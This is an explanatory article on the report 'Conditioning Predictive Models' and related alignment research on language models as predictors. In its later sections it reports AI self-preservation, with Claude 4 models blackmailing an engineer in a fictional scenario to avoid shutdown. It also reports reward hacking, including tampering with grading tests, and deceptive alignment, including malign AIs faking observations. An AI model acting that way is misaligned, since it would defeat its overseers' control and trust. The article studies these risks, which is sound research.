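# Kate Woolverton and the Report "Conditioning Predictive Models"

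## Woolverton, her co-authors and the idea of a language model as a predictor

Kate Woolverton co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) with Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson. The report is about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A language model learns from an enormous body of text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Woolverton and her co-authors therefore suppose that a powerful language model is a predictor of the world, which takes some evidence and predicts what else one would be likely to see. They ask how people could use such a predictor for difficult work without disaster, and answer that it should predict what humans would write rather than what other AI systems would write.

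### Woolverton's part in the work

The authors appear in order of contribution, with Woolverton last. Hubinger was at the AI company Anthropic and had begun the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Treutlein was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hudson at the University of Toronto. The report lists no affiliation for Woolverton or Jermyn. The five write as "we", so it seems right to credit the arguments to all of them.

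The report is dated 19 January 2023 and is more than 75 pages long. Hubinger and colleagues also published it as a sequence of seven posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Each post covers one section, except the last, which covers the open problems, the conclusion and the appendix. In about 2024, Woolverton's forum profile listed those seven posts, one earlier joint post called *Towards a better circuit prior*, and no comments.

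According to MATS's page *Johannes Treutlein*, Treutlein co-authored the report as a result of working under Hubinger in the summer 2022 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. No similar information about Woolverton, such as a MATS cohort or an employer, seems to be public.

### The diamond in the vault

The report starts from a problem called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out in 2021. Their example is a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that an AI runs the vault's defences and can spring traps on a robber. If a robber takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen showing the room with the diamond still in it, the camera image is the same as if nothing had happened.

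A model that learns only to predict camera images will predict the same picture whether the diamond is safe or its theft is well hidden. The model may still contain information about the theft, since a good predictor has to track robbers and screens. That internal information is the "latent knowledge", and the problem is how to extract it.

Simply asking might not work. One could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state. But people can grade its answers only when they can tell for themselves what happened, and two different reporters would get perfect grades in those cases. A "direct translator" gives the predictor's own account of the world, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when someone has made the camera show something false, which is when the owners most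 need the truth.

Many people have tried to break this tie. In early 2022 the centre ran a contest, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and 274,000 dollars in awards. Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for proposing to compress the predictor's state until it held enough information to answer honestly but not enough to guess what a human would believe. The centre replied that the best compression might itself rely on simulating the human, though it was unsure whether anyone could compute such a compression. It also had counterexamples to the other main families of proposals. Woolverton's earlier post, part of the same effort, proposes scoring reporters to favour those that draw on more of the predictor's model of the world, which should help the direct translator. It was presented as an improvement on earlier scoring schemes, not as a solution.

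Hubinger and colleagues instead suppose that ELK stays unsolved. They agree that it would then be dangerous to let the predictor choose actions. If people always took whichever action led to the most happy humans in the predicted images, they could easily end up in a world where humans merely look happy on camera. But planning is only one use for a predictor, and they ask whether any other use would be both safe and competitive (roughly, useful enough and cheap enough to compete with other ways of building AI) without access to the predictor's latent knowledge.

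### Cameras, hidden states and inference backwards

To apply the vault example to language models, "Conditioning Predictive Models" uses the word "camera" for any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera is the whole process by which people write about some events, part of that writing reaches the internet, and software scrapes it, filters it and cuts it into the units on which the model trains. If a model also handles images and video, its camera includes the processes that produce those too.

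The model receives information about the world only through the camera. Woolverton and her co-authors picture the model as a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by probabilities, in which most variables stand for hidden states of the world. Only some of these states affect what the camera shows. For instance, the wall on which the vault's camera hangs never appears in any image. A good predictor must still account for things out of view, because they may later enter the picture or interfere with the camera.

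Next comes conditioning, which means making the model predict what would follow if some observation were true. The usual way is to write a prompt, though the authors also count fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings). They describe the process in words and diagrams. In standard notation, with $o$ for the observation supplied, $w$ for a possible state of the world and $o'$ for the next observation, it comes to this:

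$$P(o' \mid o) = \sum_w P(o' \mid w)\,P(w \mid o), \qquad P(w \mid o) \propto P(o \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The right-hand formula is the step backwards, in which the model weights each possible world by how likely that world was to begin with and how likely it was to produce the observation. The left-hand formula is the step forwards, from those worlds to what the camera would show next.

This kind of inference can work backward in time. Woolverton and her co-authors give the example that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. The discovery did not put it there, but learning of the discovery should change what one believes about the past. Much of the method's power comes from this kind of inference. A user can supply the observation that a researcher has started a project and ask for an observation from a year later, and the model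 then has to fill in the year of work between them.

A user who conditions a model on an observation does not get to choose how the model explains it. Woolverton and her co-authors give the example of a model told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model with enough information to include the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area would discount that explanation and might infer an earthquake instead. The same observation can therefore lead to predictions of very different worlds, depending on what else the model has learned.

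There is also a limit on what one can supply in the first place. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond but not on the diamond being there. The authors call the available kind an observation conditional, and the formula above makes the difficulty exact. If the image is equally likely whether the diamond is safe or stolen behind a perfect screen, then $P(o \mid w)$ is the same for both, and

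$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{stolen} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{stolen})}$$

Seeing the image does not change the odds. More observations help only if they are more likely in one world than in the other. Woolverton and her co-authors would like, for example, to condition on an article having appeared at nytimes.com and not merely on the words "New York Times". But a web address in the training data is still an observation, and someone could have faked or mislabelled it.

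"Conditioning Predictive Models" includes a small demonstration with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model produced a text explaining that there is no single solution. When the prompt also included the words "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model produced a text that claimed to present a full solution. This shows only that the model predicted a document *claiming* to solve the problem, not that it made its best attempt at a solution. The demonstration is also limited evidence because it used one sample per prompt, from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Woolverton and her co-authors removed another example, in which a future date seemed to help, after closer investigation left them unsure that the effect was real.

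A reader of the first post, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, objected that the Bayesian network and the backward inference were very strong assumptions. One of the authors replied in the comments that they did not expect a model to implement either one and that both were "just conceptual handles". That defence is reasonable, but it means that the formulas describe an ideal predictor, and a real model may depart from that ideal in ways that we cannot foresee from the formulas.

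Woolverton and her co-authors also need the predictor to have two properties, which they assume at this stage. It must be "myopic", meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can, without distorting early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Its internal notion of the camera must also be fixed and physical, tied to an actual process of data collection.

Based on these assumptions, the report divides alignment into two tasks. *Outer alignment* is the task of getting safe and useful outputs from a model, given that it is a predictor of the right sort. *Inner alignment* is the task of making sure that training produces such a predictor and not, say, an agent with its own aims that behaves like one. Woolverton and her co-authors acknowledge that their definitions differ from the original ones, which concern "mesa-optimizers", learned models that themselves search for ways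 to meet some objective. Their usage follows an earlier scheme of Hubinger's, in which a developer first states what the finished model should be doing internally (the training goal) and then why training should produce it (the training rationale).

### Predictors and simulators

The pseudonymous writer Janus had already proposed a similar idea in the essay *Simulators* (2022), arguing that models like GPT are simulators rather than agents or tools, and can run many different characters and processes without being any of them. The essay's prediction orthogonality thesis is that a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Hubinger and colleagues think this "seems basically right", and their plan depends on it, because trying to point a predictor at trustworthy humans makes sense only if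 it can be pointed at different targets.

Woolverton and her co-authors reject a narrower hypothesis, that a language model simulates a single actor at a time, such as the text's author. They call this hypothesis common but do not attribute it to Janus, whose simulators are not limited in this way. They object that human behaviour is not well defined without an environment, since what people write depends on what has happened around them. A war correspondent's next sentence depends on the war, and the numbers in a laboratory report depend far more on the experiment than on the character of whoever typed them. A model that represented the author perfectly but not the surroundings would predict both badly.

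This argument seems right, but it shows only that a good predictor needs a great deal of information about the world beyond the writer of a text. A patchwork of local knowledge might supply that information without any unified model of the world. Woolverton and her co-authors think a model will represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant matters only roughly, because extra simulation brings diminishing returns in accuracy. They also limit the argument to highly capable models.

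In practice, the change of framing mostly affects how one thinks about a prompt. Someone with the single-author picture in mind will try to summon the right character, perhaps by telling the model that it is a brilliant mathematician. "Conditioning Predictive Models" treats the prompt as evidence, so one also has to ask what kinds of world would produce such a text. A brilliant mathematician might have written it, but so might a novelist, a hoaxer or another AI system, the case that most worries Woolverton and her co-authors. They argue that the same applies to step-by-step reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To trust those steps, one has to know what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each of them.

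The terms "simulator" and "predictor" both leave open what is going on inside the model. The report begins with nine candidate accounts of a language model, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. A model fitting any of these accounts could produce much the same text in ordinary use, so good imitation is weak evidence for any one of them. The differences would show up in unfamiliar situations.

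Another problem arises when developers turn a predictive model into something that acts, such as an assistant. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues describe a failure they call auto-suggestive delusion, which occurs when the people in the training data acted on information that the data leave out. For example, medical records might include doctors' prescriptions but not the scans the doctors relied on. In those records, a prescription is good evidence of what the scan showed. A model that imitates the doctors will write its own prescription and then continue as if a scan had justified it, although there was no scan. The model is making the same kind of backward inference that makes conditioning useful, but from its own output, so the problem affects the report's predictors as much as Janus's simulators.

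## The proposal to predict humans, and the danger of predicting other AIs

A user can get useful work out of a predictor by describing a situation in which somebody does that work and then reading the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues want that somebody to be human. Their running example is AI alignment research. The user supplies observations that make good human research likely, such as an Alignment Forum page dated 2050, and the model predicts what the researchers wrote. The authors think any equally hard task would raise the same problems. They advise against the usual chatbot setup, in which the model predicts what an AI would say next, because the predicted AI may be unsafe.

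### Early trials with GPT-3.5

"Conditioning Predictive Models" reports trying a few prompts on versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The "ARC Technical Report" prompt described earlier suggests that a small clue about a document's source can change what the model predicts.

Giving the model future dates worked less well. Woolverton and her co-authors gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often said no when an excerpt was dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date. The results were inconsistent, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100, and it accepted an article about snowy weather in New York dated July. "Conditioning Predictive Models" tentatively concludes that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. If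 so, a request for a forum post from 2050 would produce what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050, and it would contain no future research. The report suggests training on text in date order, or labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses so that a user can ask for a future date in the same format.

In another trial, text-davinci-002 wrote a short article called "The future of AI", about lost jobs and possible misuse. When then prompted with "This article was written by", it continued with "an AI writer". When the same words were placed at the top of the article instead, it gave the name Sophia. "Conditioning Predictive Models" interprets this to mean that, by the end of the article, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. That may be right, but OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model, perhaps in a way that made it more likely to call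 itself an AI, and later attempts to repeat the result produced different text.

### Why a better answer points to an AI author

An exceptionally strong game of chess recorded in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly involved a computer. A predictor can make the same inference about research, so the better the work a user asks for, the more likely it is to predict an AI author instead of a human one. This also becomes more likely as AI systems improve and write more of the text on the internet.

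Some of those AIs may be malign. If a user asks for a full solution to alignment published a year from now, the model might infer that the most likely source is a deceptive AI that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow.

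If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, predicting the future is fairly safe, but the world was already fairly safe. If they are likely to exist, the predictions become dangerous just when people most need the help. "Conditioning Predictive Models" accepts this. The plan therefore reduces risk only if a user can find conditions under which the model predicts humans even though dangerous AIs are likely in reality.

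### The floor

Since users can condition only on observations, and a capable enough AI could fake observations, no condition can rule such an AI out. Let $m$ be the probability that the model gives to a hidden malign superintelligence that can and would fake whatever the user asks to see. Let $q$ be the probability of that observation in a world without one. Then

$$P(\text{malign source} \mid \text{observation}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,q}$$

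Suppose, for illustration, that $m$ is 0.001. If the user conditions on something fairly unusual, with $q = 0.05$, there is about a 2% chance that the superintelligence is the source. If the user conditions on something extraordinary, with $q = 0.0001$, the chance is about 91%. The two explanations are equally likely when $q$ is about equal to $m$, and for any smaller $q$ the superintelligence is a more likely source than people.

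A user can add news coverage and signed endorsements to rule out a parody or an April Fools' joke, but this doesn't rule out a forgery by a superintelligence, which could fake the endorsements as well as the document. Each addition doesn't change the numerator and can only make $q$ smaller.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the AI would fake the observations. It would have to know which observations people were going to condition on and arrange for the world to match them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the floor drops if this is less than certain. If only one such AI in a hundred would fake the observation, the 91% in the example becomes about 9%. They also suggest that a model might account for surprisingly good research by predicting a world in which the whole field is further along, which would be much less worrying. Nobody knows what value of $m$ a real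 model would have, or whether its predictions would follow the formula closely. Still, the direction of the argument seems right, and $m$ should rise as powerful AI becomes more plausible.

### Attempts to keep AIs out of the prediction

One remedy is to condition on events that would slow AI down. "Conditioning Predictive Models" gives examples including a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in AI investment and a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such events make it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI in the years the model is predicting. They don't lower the minimum risk, which comes from the chance that such an AI already exists in secret. If the model has learned enough about international politics to assign a nuclear war an extremely low probability, a faked war may also be the better explanation for the evidence it is given. Predicting only the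 very near future has a similar drawback, because a great discovery in a month is harder to explain than the same discovery in ten years.

Predicting the past does lower the floor. A model trained only on text from before powerful AI might assign a one-in-a-million probability to a hidden superintelligence. With that figure, which is also invented, the extraordinary condition above would leave only a 1% chance of a malign source. But developers would have to give up all the later data, and perhaps much of the model's ability. They could instead train on everything and ask about a past that differs from the real one, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. The model's training data would then show that the war never happened, and the model might infer that the prompt was fiction or manipulation.

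Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns a camera that never shows such text. This needs a nearly perfect filter, since the model would learn from a few missed documents that AI text sometimes gets through. Even a perfect filter might fail, because a malign superintelligence could persuade humans to write what it wanted.

Another approach is to split a large problem into many short predictions, each likely enough to stay well above the floor. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of predicting a malign AI, a user can expect about one bad run in every $1/p$ runs. At the 2% of the earlier example, that is one in 50, and the chance of at least one bad run among 50 is about 64%. The runs also have to stay separate, because feeding one run's results into the next would show the model a year of research appearing overnight, which is very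 improbable. Woolverton and her co-authors note an exception to the $1/p$ rule. If the users are uncertain whether malign AIs are behind such texts but the model is not, then the runs are all good or all bad, and extra runs add no risk.

Another option is to accept that the prediction will include AIs and try to make them safe, by conditioning on better coordination between laboratories or on a safer way of building AI. But someone who knew a safe way to build powerful AI could just use it, so "Conditioning Predictive Models" treats this option mainly as a backstop. Its remaining advice is to ask for less. A user can try less and less likely conditions and stop when the answers stop improving, because going further only adds risk. None of this works for tasks beyond what some conceivable group of humans could achieve.

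### Predictions that affect their own outcome

Even without a malign AI, a prediction can change the thing it predicts. "Conditioning Predictive Models" gives the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A predicted rise might have come true in the same way. If the model takes its own influence into account, accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast it should give, and it may favour whichever outcome is easiest to predict. That is worrying because predictable worlds are not generally good ones, and the report points out that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

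It is unclear whether a language model would do this. In ordinary training its predictions don't affect the text it is predicting, so it is neither rewarded nor penalised for considering its influence. The answer depends on how the model generalises to situations in which people act on its predictions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers asking the model about a counterfactual world in which nobody sees its prediction. A world where people simply ignored a powerful predictor would be strange enough to suggest that something had gone wrong. The report therefore proposes that people commit in advance to let a random number decide whether they look, and that the user then condition on the number that means "don't look". The model might still give weight to the possibility that an AI had tampered with the number. It might also expect other predictors to guess its output and act on it,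 so that the prediction would still affect the outcome. In the report's view, the condition therefore has to exclude every powerful AI, not just the malign ones.

A more direct remedy would be consequence-blindness, meaning that the model never takes the effects of its predictions into account. This property is hard to define precisely because a prediction can have effects through its readers, other AIs or the questions that people ask next. "Conditioning Predictive Models" does not give a reliable way to train for it.

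### What scoring rules can and cannot do

Two of Woolverton's co-authors, Treutlein and Hudson, went on to study the problem mathematically. A scoring rule scores a forecast against what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with beliefs $q$ gets the highest expected score only by reporting $q$. The usual training objective for language models is strictly proper. However, reporting $q$ is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had shown that proper rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect outcomes, and had proposed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that avoids the problem.

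*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats the forecaster's beliefs as a function $f(p)$ of the forecast $p$. A forecast is honest if $f(p) = p$, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. An honest forecast can score worse than a dishonest one. In the share price example, suppose (with invented numbers) that when the model forecasts a fall with probability $x$, the real probability of a fall becomes $0.3 + 0.5x$. The only honest forecast is then 60%, which has an expected score of 0.52 under the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule. A forecast of 100% overstates the danger, but it raises the real probability to 80% and has an expected score of 0.60.

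Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, they can design a rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. But accuracy must then matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which makes the rule impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

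They also found that the problem can be avoided by changing how the forecaster optimises. Training treats the world's reaction to the last forecast as fixed, improves the forecast against that reaction, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this process settles on an honest forecast, though not necessarily a good one. In their example of a newspaper predicting a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate, and which one training reaches may depend on where it starts.

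*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each possible action and then picks the best one. A single forecaster may lie here too. Suppose action A gives a good outcome half the time and action B a quarter of the time. B is easier to predict, so a forecaster can earn a better score by understating A's chance of a good outcome so that the decision-maker chooses B. Earlier work showed that no scoring rule can prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

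Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the average of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easy case, because that raises everyone's score equally. He proves that, if the forecasts are combined in a suitable way, then in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own answer) the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about that action. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can achieve this, so this sort of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way became more accurate about all the actions, while models trained in the ordinary way became less accurate overall as they learned to steer the choice.

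The theorems assume that the forecasters all know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption only a little, by drawing two slightly different predictions from one model. The method also doesn't make it safe to predict other AIs, since even an honest forecast of what a malign AI would write is dangerous to read.

### Experiments on training text about AI

If a model learns what AIs are like from its training data, stories and research papers about dangerous AI might make it behave worse when it plays an AI. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes as TurnTrout, named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the effect is still "pretty hypothetical". Several groups have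 tested the idea.

In 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, including Treutlein and Hubinger, published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The team used a language model to help write two sets of artificial documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that Claude never does it. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model of their main series, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, but some milder ones survived.

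In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned choice before any fine-tuning. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

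| Training text | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With about 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With about 1% added text on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Aligned examples had a much larger effect than misaligned ones. After fine-tuning, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added aligned examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained with added misaligned text also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Their models were small, each question had only two answers, and they had the budget for only one training run per condition.

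These results bear only indirectly on the remedies above. The filter removed text *about* AIs, while Woolverton and her co-authors wanted to remove text *by* AIs. The most successful treatment added billions of tokens (fragments of text) that AIs had written, which would work against the goal of having the model predict only humans. The tests also measured how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant, which is the use the proposal advises against. The results mostly support the backstop, in which the AIs in the prediction are at least more likely to be aligned.

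Anthropic has tried something similar on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They think this happened mainly because safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what their original training data suggested an AI would do. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on both documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

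Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found more reason for scepticism in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships, who either followed a fair-minded charter or maximised profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

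The charter documents also only partly increased obedience to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the documents raised obedience to those rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. The drop from 90% to 13% is roughly what one would expect of a predictor, since the ambiguous examples give no information about motive and the 164 clear ones give a lot. But ordinary learning from examples would explain the drop just as well, so the experiment can't show that the model was weighing evidence about whom to predict.

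## Whether training produces a predictor, and whether fine-tuning keeps it one

The plan to predict humans works only if the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is probably the easiest goal to train into a powerful model without making it deceptive. They are much less sure that the model remains a predictor after developers fine-tune it, as they do with nearly every model the public uses.

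### Why prediction may be easy to learn

"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers nine accounts of a language model and quickly drops four, including the loose collection of heuristics, because the authors doubt that such a model could reach human-level ability. That leaves two kinds of agent that try to score well at prediction, two kinds of predictor that differ in how they represent their camera, and a deceptive agent. The deceptive agent has some other long-term goal and predicts well in training only because doing so helps it pursue that goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

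The main argument in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is about simplicity. If training favours simpler solutions, the number of bits needed to specify each model's goal matters. The report counts only the bits needed on top of a good model of the world, since every candidate needs one. By that measure, "predict the data" takes very few bits, because almost all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, and what remains is a short formula for the error. "Satisfy human preferences" takes many bits, because the model must also contain a specification of those preferences, or at least of where to find them in its model of the world. A deceptive agent doesn't need that specification, since it can have a very simple goal and work out what its overseers want to hear as it goes along.

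Suppose each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a solution. Deception is then favoured by about a million to one if human preferences take 20 bits more to specify than the simplest long-term goal, but by only two to one if prediction takes one bit more. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely real training follows such a rule. But the example shows that the argument removes most of deception's advantage without necessarily making the predictor more likely than deception.

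Deception could also arise from the order in which a model learns things. The model might first learn rough substitutes for the intended goal, then come to understand its training well enough to see what the trainers want. It could then protect its own goals by pretending to share theirs. This is also less likely with a simple goal, which the model may have learned fully before it understands its situation.

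Pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, helps in two other ways. It gives the model little reason to learn about itself and its own training, which a deceptive agent has to understand. It also scores each prediction separately, so nothing directly rewards the model for caring about the future.

Neither feature is a guarantee. In a comment on the forum post by Hubinger and colleagues, Jacob Pfau objected that self-knowledge becomes more useful as developers filter their training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that self-knowledge helps in pre-training, but less than in training where the model acts in the world. Also, since humans plan far ahead, a model that predicts them well must contain mechanisms for long-term planning, which later training could repurpose.

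### What the simplicity argument leaves out

A predictor also needs an account of its camera, which the bit count above does not include. The account has to cover odd cases, such as a future in which the model could be predicting any of several data streams, or one in which no humans are left to collect data. A deceptive agent might not need to store such an account, because it could adopt whichever one gave it the most power.

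However, a deceptive agent also needs something like a camera. If it wants paperclips, it needs a way to tell how many there are in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the answer depends on which is simpler to describe, the process that collected the data or the agent's goal. They suggest making data collection as simple as possible. That seems sensible, but there is no established way to measure the complexity of either one inside a real model, so their case for predictors depends on a comparison that nobody has made.

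Predictions about an imagined world also can't be checked, so a deceptive model asked for alignment research from a fictional 2050 could write almost anything. "Conditioning Predictive Models" does not treat this as a major problem, because it considers spot checks unreliable anyway. A deceptive model might recognise a check, or gamble that no one will make one, and a single bad output could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The report favours preventing deception over containing it, which makes its case depend even more on the simplicity argument.

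Even a genuine predictor could be dangerous if it solved hard problems by searching internally for useful programs, since it might find and run a misaligned one. Unlike an aligned agent, it would have no preference for avoiding this. "Conditioning Predictive Models" suggests moving more of the reasoning into written steps, so that no single internal step becomes powerful enough to run such a search before people have tools to oversee it.

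### Anthropic capture

The simplest way for a model to represent its camera may be to consider every process that could have produced its data and weigh each one by the evidence. "Conditioning Predictive Models" calls such a model a general inductor. One possible process is a computer simulation, and a malign future AI might run many simulations of the model's training to influence its output. If the model gave this possibility enough weight, it might predict that whoever was running the simulation was about to change the world in some arbitrary way. This imagined simulator would then in effect control the model's predictions.

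Woolverton and her co-authors call this *anthropic capture*, after anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers can infer from their own existence and situation. (It has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.) It could happen because the model thinks simulations likely from the start, or because a user supplies a strange condition that makes them seem likely. For an observation $o$, the odds are

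$$\frac{P(\text{simulation} \mid o)}{P(\text{real} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{simulation})}{P(o \mid \text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{simulation})}{P(\text{real})}$$

A condition lowers the odds of a simulation only if it is less likely in a simulation than in reality. But a simulation can contain anything that a real camera can show, so no condition the user asks for would rule it out. An unlikely condition may even raise the odds. If the user asks for a random number with a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up, and the model thinks a simulator would certainly have arranged it, the odds of a simulation rise a thousandfold. This also weakens the earlier proposal to condition on a random number that people take as a signal not to look at the prediction.

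Users could lower the risk from a hidden superintelligence by asking about a time before anyone could have built one, but this doesn't help with anthropic capture, because someone could simulate 1990 as easily as 2030. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning is very unlikely to solve the problem, so they want the predictor's camera to be physical, such as the process that copied certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Training might produce such a predictor anyway, since keeping track of simulations doesn't improve predictions of the training data. But a model that learned a very general method of inference would include simulations as a side effect, and Hubinger and colleagues think developers could only tell which kind of model they have with tools for inspecting its internals. They list how models represent their cameras as an open problem, and for now anthropic capture seems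 to be a conjecture about future systems.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Developers usually turn a pre-trained model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, and a second model is trained to predict their judgements. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that get high predicted ratings, or "reward".

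The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that a predictor fine-tuned with RLHF is still a predictor, but fixed on one condition, such as "what follows is a helpful answer". If so, the advice about choosing safe conditions still applies, with the reward setting the condition instead of the prompt. If RLHF instead produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal, there is no reason to expect a different condition to make it stop. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail.

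One way training could turn a predictor into an agent is by stripping it down. Suppose developers reward helpfulness, and the model at first predicts a very helpful character. It no longer has to predict war reports or laboratory notes, so training may discard everything except the machinery that works out how the character would reach its goals. That machinery would then choose the model's outputs directly.

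The hypothesis could also fail if the condition takes too many bits to store. A prompt supplies its condition from outside the model, but a fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights. Describing "the right sort of helpful assistant" may take many bits, perhaps more than describing an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself how to earn reward. Deceptive agents would then regain the advantage they lost in pre-training.

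The authors think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts, since RLHF starts from a model they think is a predictor. They also suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the fine-tuning, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it has to keep its general ability to predict.

### Reward as evidence

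The penalty has a mathematical justification, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) set out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a text $x$, and let $r(x)$ be its reward. Training looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The best possible model is

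$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the training objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = b\log Z - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

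The term $b \log Z$ doesn't depend on the new model, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

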